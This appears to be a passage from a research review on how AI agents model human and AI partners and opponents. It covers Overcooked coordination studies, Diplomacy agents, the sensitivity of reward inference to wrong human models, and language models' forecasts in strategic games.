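Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, and their team earns 20 points for each soup they serve. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and put it in a dish. The researchers designed five kitchens that make coordination hard in different ways. In one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In another, a counter separates them and one has to pass everything to the other.

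For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. They built one human model from half of the recordings for training agents, and a separate one from the other half to stand in for people during testing. One agent trained by self-play, another in a population of three agents, and a third with the first human model as its partner.

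The first two agents scored very well with their training partners and far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, it also scored more with a person than two people did together.

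The result is less secure than those figures suggest. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). Real users may test an unfamiliar machine in the same way.

The researchers also describe some typical misunderstandings between people and the self-play agents:

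| Kitchen | What the agent had learned | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pots | Use only the top pot | Used both pots | The agent waited at the top pot while the person filled the other |
| Ring-shaped corridor | Expect traffic in one direction | Went either way | They collided until the person gave way |
| Cramped room | Always carry soup out by the same path | Sometimes stood in the way | The agent kept pushing until the person moved |

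The agent trained with the human model used both pots. In the corridor, it kept to the shorter route when fetching soup but usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions. People also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in couldn't do. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences were smaller with real people than in simulation.

An agent can also perform poorly if it relies too precisely on a human model. The researchers wrote a planning program that computed near-optimal replies to the human model, then tested it with the stand-in. It did much worse than a planner that knew the stand-in's policy, because the two cooks often got stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game. To keep planning feasible, the researchers had made both human models always choose their most likely action, so no random move broke the loop.

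### Replacing human data with varied partners

The human model might have helped only because it behaved erratically and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that varied artificial partners can be enough. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents from different random starts and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learns to play well with all 96 of these fixed partners. The different starts produce different conventions, such as which way to walk round the kitchen, and the three versions represent different levels of skill.

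In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games in five kitchens and earned 10 cents for every dish served. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with an agent trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred it to the other agents, although the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

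Training with less skilled partners, both untrained and half-trained, was essential. With a behaviour-cloned stand-in for a person as its partner, the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 10.6 team deliveries a game if it had trained with these less skilled partners and 4.7 if it had not. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. People in the study often stood still, which a skilled self-play partner rarely does, and one participant said that some agents "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Increasing the number of self-play agents used in training from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the stand-in from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

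Human data may still be useful. The agent trained with the human model in this study beat self-play, even though that model came from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers set aside for testing. Fictitious Co-Play did poorly in the harder Overcooked V2, even with other agents as partners.

Varied training partners may also all share a goal that a particular person doesn't have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and so cooks only with tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this and added onions to the person's tomato soups, which made them worthless. Strouse and colleagues say their method doesn't teach an agent to infer preferences.

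Another approach trains agents on deliberately different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained by the paper's method, CoMeDi, beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

*CooT* (2025), which studies transformers that adapt to their partner in context, also used Overcooked for its human study. Participants played seven games in each of three kitchens, with a different agent in each game. Strouse and colleagues also changed the partner after every game. These designs measure how well an agent works with a stranger, but provide little evidence of how the two would adapt to each other over weeks. The task is also unusually simple, since both players know the rules and share one score.

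### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Players therefore need temporary allies, even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

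Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. An adversary trained against DORA beat it about 90% of the time. Like KataGo, DORA was stronger than the best human players but still exploitable.

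In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one copy of a program against six copies of another. In unfinished games, each player's score is proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold, and equally good players average about 14.3% each. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games. The "human-started" program also learned by self-play, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept using one of them to propose moves during training.

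| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored slightly less than an equal share among human-like players, but any other program scored very badly among six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had probably reached an equilibrium quite different from the one people play. If two players want to attack a third, for example, they must agree on which one attacks and which one supports. Either arrangement can be stable, but a player who expects the wrong one wastes the move. Two runs of the same training method also learned incompatible conventions, as in Hanabi. With only two players, there are no allies to coordinate with, and the guarantees for two-player zero-sum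 games apply.

### Staying close to human play

One solution is to make the agent pay a penalty for departing from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, build on an earlier method called piKL, in which each player maximises

u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected score from policy π, and τ is a behaviour-cloned estimate of how people play. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a)), so copying human play exactly costs nothing. The weight λ determines how much expected score the player will give up to stay close to τ. If Q(a) is the expected score from action a against the other players' current policies, the best policy under this penalty is

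π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose a certain move 90% of the time and an alternative with an expected score 0.05 higher the other 10%. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses the alternative 15% of the time. This rises to 94% with λ at 0.01 and to almost 100% with λ at 0.0001. At any λ, the player never chooses a move that people never make, however high its expected score.

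Bakhtin and colleagues assume that other players have different values of λ, which amounts to a list of types, ranging from players who stick closely to human habits to players who mainly pursue a higher score. Their program, Diplodocus, works out how such a mixed group would play, then chooses its own move with a very low λ. It therefore models the others as broadly human but chooses its own moves mainly to score well. The researchers trained two versions with slightly different values of λ.

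The researchers tested the programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people recruited from Diplomacy websites and mailing lists. Every game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The table also includes DORA and BRBot, which was trained to best-respond to the behaviour-cloned human policy. The last column comes from separate games among programs only.

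| Program | Average score with people | Rating rank among 43 regular participants | Average score with other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

Each program played only 50 games with people, so the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. The gap between DORA and both versions of Diplodocus is much clearer.

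Diplodocus also outscored BRBot in the games among programs, where standard errors were about 1 point. Behaviour cloning tends to produce a weaker player than the people it copies, so a best response to it can rely on blunders that people rarely make. Diplodocus assumes fewer blunders because it models players as caring about their score. Starting from human play without a penalty wasn't enough either, since a program trained that way drifted away from human habits and averaged 15% in the games among programs.

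These results come from hobbyists playing one game without conversation, and the method needs a large record of human games. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with. This is some evidence that people can understand its play.

### Mistaking a habit for a preference

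The penalty keeps an agent's behaviour compatible with people's, but an assistant also needs to know what a person is trying to achieve. Inferring a goal from actions, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, requires a model of how goals lead to actions. The usual choice is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, which adds a factor β to LOQA's assumption about how its opponent chooses:

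P(a) proportional to exp(β × Q(a))

Q(a) is how much action a is worth to the person, including its later consequences. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the best action more reliably. In this model, people can make mistakes, but worse mistakes are rarer.

A habit can break that assumption. Suppose a commuter takes the main road home on nine days out of ten, purely from habit. The side road is quicker, and the commuter would be better off by 1 unit for taking it. With β at 1, noisy rationality predicts that someone with these preferences would take the main road only 27% of the time. An assistant that sees 90% therefore infers

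Q(main road) − Q(side road) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2

when the true difference is −1. If the assistant takes over the driving, it will use the main road every day, and the commuter will lose 1 unit each time. More data only makes the assistant more confident. Setting β to 10 shrinks the inferred difference to 0.22, but the main road still looks better, as it does for any positive β.

The assistant could add a term for habit to its model, but a strong habit and a strong preference would then explain the record equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that choosing the simplest overall explanation does not solve this general problem. The assistant needs other evidence, such as what the commuter does in an unfamiliar town or says when asked.

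*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example of a short-sighted person, who walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A noisily rational person would do this only if the nearby reward was not much worse, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that it was not much worse. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the irrational behaviour did. When the learner knew how the person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made the goal easier to infer.

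### Small errors in the human model

The commuter's habit differs greatly from the assumed model, which predicts 27% where the truth is 90%. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that small errors are no safer in the worst case. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose goal the learner gets badly wrong.

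The proof uses a hypothetical person who would be extremely likely to choose exactly the recorded actions if they had a quite different goal. The extra probability covers such a narrow range of actions that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But it makes the different goal the best explanation of the recorded actions, and a learner that uses the standard model doesn't account for this.

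Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, and prove a more encouraging result for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

Here the goal is a set of numbers, and the divergence is again Kullback–Leibler. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks around the goals that best explain it. The result requires c to be positive for both the person and the model. This rules out, for example, someone who becomes less likely to choose chocolate as its value rises and then more likely again. Under these conditions, halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the error.

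Their experiments agreed with this result. In small grid worlds, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a landing pad to one side. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its human model from near-perfect flying towards the way these people flew. However, the goal in these tests was a single number, and real preferences are far more complicated.

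In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) apply a stricter test by asking which departures from a model are guaranteed to leave the learner with an acceptable goal, such as one that ranks all policies correctly. A wrong β passes if the person really is noisily rational, because it multiplies every inferred value by the same positive number and so preserves the ranking.

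Their later results are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a measure of distance between two goals that is zero only when both rank all policies identically. They conclude that even very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between the goals' numbers. If the main road's advantage is 0.01 in one goal and −0.01 in another, the numbers are close, but the goals lead to opposite routes. Advantages of 1 and 100 lead to the same route even though the numbers are far apart.

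The two groups ask partly different questions. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible goal, while Hong and colleagues test a few plausible human biases in simple tasks. A designer can expect a better human model to help in tasks like these, but can't assume that a nearly correct one is safe. The risk increases when an assistant uses the inferred goal in a new environment because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some environments greatly amplify small errors in that goal.

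### What people expect from AI opponents

People can misjudge AI systems too. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested this with a guessing game in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. Ties split the prize. If everyone expects the others to reason without limit, they all choose 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. People usually choose much higher numbers, which researchers often explain by level-k reasoning.

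In April 2024, 72 university students played the game once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They learned the results only at the end.

| | Against students | Against language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 29 | 23 |
| Share choosing 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Both differences were statistically significant. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the language models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize. Students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other parts of the experiment were more likely to choose 0 against the models.

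Both language models chose 50. The students who chose 0 had greatly overestimated them but still won. Against two players who choose 50, a choice of 0 makes the average 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won, so these students had no model regret even though their model was wrong. If one of the language models had chosen 30 instead, 0 would have lost and 20 would have won.

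The students always played against the language models after playing against people, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the game against people came at the start. Without that session, the difference in average choices fell to about 4 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). Choices of 0 still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the evidence for this increase was weaker (p = 0.066).

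The experiment covers one game, played once against each kind of opponent by students from a single university. Language models have also improved greatly since ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, so expecting one to choose 0 may be more accurate now. Expecting cooperation could matter more outside this game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, someone who cooperates because they expect a language model to do the same gets −3 instead of −1 if it defects.

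## Language models predicting people and other AI systems

The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment had to guess how a language model would play. An agent built on a language model faces the reverse problem when it deals with a person, and a similar one when it deals with another AI system. It usually has no separate opponent model trained on records of play, so it predicts others' behaviour from what the language model learned in training and from the conversation so far.

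### Expecting people to calculate

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between two gambles. At least 15 people had already made each choice. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which gamble a person would choose. They compared the models' answers with people's real choices and with the gamble that pays more on average.

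People tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely, so many would take a certain $4 over a 50% chance of $10, although the gamble is worth $5 on average. Across all the problems, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the option that paid more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with that option and 0.61 with what people chose. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to the human choices.

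Reasoning did little to improve the forecasts. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices rose from 0.60 without reasoning to 0.64 with it, but its mean squared error also rose, from 0.14 to 0.16. Part of that error comes from overconfidence, because the models gave the same answer every time when they used reasoning, in effect forecasting that everyone would make the same choice. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, even though the gamble is the more popular option.

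People make a similar mistake about each other. In an older psychology experiment, participants looked at 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally, with some noise. Liu and colleagues gave the same choices to GPT-4o, and its ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human one. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was still 0.87. Someone checking a language model's account of another person's motives may therefore find it convincing because they share the model's bias. The researchers had no human forecasts for the gambles, so they couldn't test whether people would have predicted those choices better than the models did.

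These models date from 2024, and later studies have addressed the question only indirectly. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to judge the likely result of 121 board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses, before playing them. In the 78 games where the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, people's judgements explained 62% of the variation in that result, compared with 71% for OpenAI's o3 and 82% for its successor GPT-5. But GPT-5's judgements matched people's less well than o3's did, and the researchers found it harder to make GPT-5 imitate a novice.

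The main question in that study was about the games themselves, so GPT-5 was right to come closer to perfect play. It would be wrong only if it assumed that people see a game the same way. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models make more human-like choices in tasks about preferences but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. That result also concerns the models' own answers, not their predictions about people, so it is unclear whether current models still expect people to be too rational.

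### How deep to reason against people

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play the guessing game that Barak and Costa-Gomes used, in which the number closest to a fraction of the average wins. They described the opponents to each model and repeated each question 50 times. The models usually chose lower numbers than people did, and the researchers conclude from this that the models played in a more sophisticated way.

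However, a lower number isn't always better. The table covers games with 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average. Its third column gives the number that would hit the target exactly if the other 17 players' average matched the human average in the original experiments.

| Opponents | People's average | Ideal choice | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
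| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Llama came closest to equilibrium play and was furthest from the ideal choice against the mixed group of students, because it greatly overestimated how many steps of reasoning they would take. GPT-4o did well against that group but overestimated the numbers that game theorists would choose. Every model in the table chose lower numbers against the conference audience than against the economics students, so the models adjusted to the description of their opponents. The prompt also described each model as having the same skills and education as its opponents. Its choice may therefore reflect a prediction of how such a person would play as well as a prediction of what the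 others would do.

With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 can't lose and needs no opponent model. Against first-year students, the language models' choices still averaged between 19 and 26.

*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports too little depth rather than too much, with model agents reasoning at level 0 to 1, below the usual human level. Differences between models may explain much of the disagreement about depth. In Alekseenko and colleagues' game against the mixed group of students, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 42.5 and one with 405 billion averaged 17.7.

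Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared people and six models in rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. One program repeated a winning move and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The models beat this program by an average of 14.6 points and people beat it by 6.3. The other program repeated any move that lost, so anyone who won a round could keep winning with the same move. People beat it by 24.7 points, but the models lost to it by 15.6.

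The models may have expected a losing player to change its move, as people often do. A model that has just won with paper against rock would expect its opponent to play paper next, play scissors and lose to another rock. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost by 52.7 points while Claude 3.7 won by 13.3. Each model's average seems to come from only a few matches.

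### Games that can reveal depth

A choice in most standard games doesn't show how deeply the player reasoned. Matching pennies has only two actions, so many levels of reasoning must lead to the same choice. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a negotiation in which two agents get what they ask for only if their requests add up to no more than a shared pool. If the pool holds ten items and a level-0 agent asks for seven, a level-1 agent asks for the remaining three. A level-2 agent then asks for seven, as the level-0 agent did.

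Zhang and Sarkar therefore require every level up to some maximum K to choose a different action, a condition they call level-K distinguishability. They adapted three known games and designed a fourth to meet it up to level 9 or 10:

- In the modified 11–20 game, each player asks for a number from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for asking 1 less. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66 and so on.
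- In the all-pay auction, players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids. Level 0 bids 0, and each further level bids 1 more.
- In the Nash demand game, each player demands from 1 to 20 out of a prize of 20. If the demands fit, both players get them. If not, the lower demand gets 80% of what it asked for and the higher gets nothing. The levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11, and then 9.
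- In the ring game, five players in a circle choose numbers from 1 to 20. They receive their number plus 10 if it is 3 below the left neighbour's, or plus 3 if it is 7 above the right neighbour's. The levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on.

The ring game also reveals when a model extrapolates a pattern instead of working out the best response. A model that continues the sequence 20, 17, 14 by subtracting 3 each time answers incorrectly at level 4, where the best response jumps from 11 to 18.

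### A described opponent and 30 past moves

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and developers have since released stronger models. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, and the correct answer was always the action one level above the opponent's. The prompt either described how the opponent reasoned or showed only 30 of its past moves. Those moves were partly random, but the opponent's intended move was the most likely one, except at level 0, where the moves were completely random. The table shows the share of correct answers with a description and then with past moves, at the lowest of three noise settings.

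| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% / 81.0% | 54.0% / 14.0% | 49.0% / 2.0% | 41.1% / 61.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% / 90.5% | 92.5% / 10.0% | 83.5% / 1.0% | 86.0% / 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% / 90.0% | 87.5% / 14.0% | 88.0% / 2.5% | 71.1% / 65.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% / 80.5% | 91.0% / 18.0% | 86.5% / 0.5% | 86.7% / 55.0% |

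When the models were given a description, their errors came from wrong beliefs about the opponent, and their actions almost always fitted the beliefs they had written down. Zhang and Sarkar checked the written reasoning and found that Sonnet, the weakest of the four models, computed each best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps. Above level 4, it consistently stopped one level short. If answers one level off count as correct, Sonnet scores at least 91% in every game.

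The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the fall to under 3% in the Nash demand game reflects a failure to infer the opponent's level from its moves. The answer scored as correct is the best reply to an opponent that always makes its intended move, but these opponents sometimes made other moves. By the paper's noise formula, a level-5 opponent demands 15 only about 49% of the time, and nearly all its other demands are lower. Against this opponent, the scored answer of 14 would earn about 5.5 on average, while a demand of 12 would earn 8.4. The same problem arises at every level of this game, so a player who replied perfectly to these noisy opponents would score close to 0%.

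The noise also seems to explain much of the drop in the all-pay auction. Against most of these opponents, the best bid is one higher than the scored answer, and between 77.5% and 89.5% of the models' answers were within one level of it. The results therefore show that the models' choices changed when they had to rely on past moves, but not that the models misread those moves.

Zhang and Sarkar also point to two cases in which models held correct beliefs but acted on them badly. Against the random opponent, the models' actions went several levels beyond the answer scored as correct. In the Nash demand game, that answer is 19, which earns about 1.7 against random demands, whereas 10 earns 9. Against the level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the models recognised that it usually asks for 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of the scored answer, 50. Because this opponent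 asks for 52 only about 76% of the time, 50 earns about 68.3 on average and 70 earns 70. Asking for 70 may therefore be a sensible allowance for noise rather than a failure to act on a belief.

### Correct information that goes unused

Xie and colleagues separated forecasting from acting more clearly by scoring choices against the opponent's true probabilities. They had GPT-5.4 study records of hide-and-seek games against programs that learn, some of which also model the other player. GPT-5.4 reported what it thought the opponent expected, then forecast the opponent's move and chose its own. In one set of matches, its reports about the opponent's expectations had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%.

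In another set, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's reports with the opponent's true expectations. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. The expected loss from poor choices fell by 0.19 a round, in a game where a player wins or loses 1 each round. GPT-5.4's main weakness was therefore inferring the opponent's expectations. However, the test covered only 54 decisions, and a very simple rule could also turn the true expectations into a good move.

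Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that language models had a larger problem acting on information. They trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to predict hidden facts about a game from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to direct questions. In about 95% of repeated two-action games, the model would have earned more by playing a best response to the probe's estimate of the opponent's policy. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible result.

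The opponents in these games had fixed policies, so a good estimate of their behaviour is little more than a count of past actions. A predictor trained directly on the record of play did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe's results don't show that the system has an excellent opponent model that it ignores. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, unlike those in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment. Still, an agent that has the count available and doesn't use it does as badly as one with a wrong model.

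Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but did not reliably raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 did improve when given extra information, but it is a stronger model, and the information was the truth rather than an estimate.

### Forecasting other AI systems

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini controlled rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, they forecast the other side's next action on a scale where 1,000 means strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's forecasts were wrong by 97 points on average and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2's forecasts also understated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average.

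Average errors of this size may hide the ones that matter. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled nuclear posturing (175 points) but then made a strategic nuclear threat (850 points). A player that believed the signal would have underestimated Claude's action by 675 points. The study reports that the models were often accurate, partly because they tracked whether an opponent's signals had matched its actions, but could be catastrophically wrong at the most important moments. These averages can't be converted into losses, because a forecast that is 43 points too low does no harm if the right reply stays the same.

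Xie and colleagues report payoffs between models, but they did not score forecasts in those matches. Their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, trained against a program that models another learner, averaged +2.3 points over 50 rounds against that program as the seeker, who wants to match, and −1.2 as the hider. Against GPT-5.4, it scored +1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider. A version trained by reinforcement learning earned more than 33 points in either role against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Against GPT-5.4, it lost 8.6 points as the seeker and 17.5 as the hider. Skill learned against simple programs evidently did not carry over to another language model.

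Sobotka and colleagues scored language models' beliefs in a simplified three-player poker game, where the models played one another and each had to infer the others' cards from their bets. They measured how closely changes in the probe's estimates followed the changes that Bayes' rule requires. By the third turn, this correlation had fallen below half its initial value. In the longer repeated games against fixed opponents, Llama's updates were about the right size at first and then became too small. Such an agent would be slow to notice when an opponent changes its behaviour after several predictable rounds.

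None of these studies directly tests whether a model assumes that others reason as it does. GPT-4o's behaviour in the gambling experiment fits that idea, because when Liu and colleagues asked it to choose as a participant would, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the higher-paying gamble, close to the 0.94 for its predictions of other people. In the guessing game, a description of the opponents was enough to change the models' choices, so any such assumption isn't fixed. GPT-5.2's forecasts in the nuclear crises would also make sense if it were more restrained than its rivals and expected the same restraint from them, but the forecasting errors alone can't establish that. A direct test would compare a model's forecast of another system with what the model itself does in the same position.

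### Memorised games, wording and stated reasons

A language model may play a famous game well from memory, since decades of published research cover the guessing game and the prisoner's dilemma. Zhang and Sarkar cite one study in which models did much worse once researchers replaced named games with randomly generated payoffs. In another, models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in payoffs had made it wrong. An agent that relies on recall takes its opponent model from textbooks, and that model may not fit the opponent it meets. New games such as Zhang and Sarkar's ring and Collins and colleagues' board games reduce this problem, but they are further from anything people do.

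The wording of a prompt can affect a language model's choices as much as the identity of its opponent. When Alekseenko and colleagues repeated their experiments with a paraphrased prompt, the overall patterns held, but individual averages changed considerably. Against the mixed group of students, GPT-4o mini's average choice rose from 22.2 to 33.5 and Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5, so both moved further from the ideal choice of 24.

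Asking a model for a forecast can also change how it plays. When Xie and colleagues had models write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing, GPT-5.4's score as the hider rose by 9 points per 50-round match against the program that models another learner. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 27 points as the seeker and 32 as the hider against the program that repeats winning moves. Differences in prompts and software may account for part of Qwen's drop.

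A written forecast may not be the reason for the move that follows it. In Zhang and Sarkar's trials with past moves, Sonnet was correct 40% of the time when it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its choice, and 19% of the time when it did not. It wrote this in only 6% of trials, and such remarks may be more common in games where the scored answer is easier to reach. Zhang and Sarkar checked only whether beliefs and actions were consistent, which doesn't show that one caused the other. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models consistently favoured certain action letters, which partly accounted for their poor choices. This bias would be unlikely to appear in a strategic explanation of a move.
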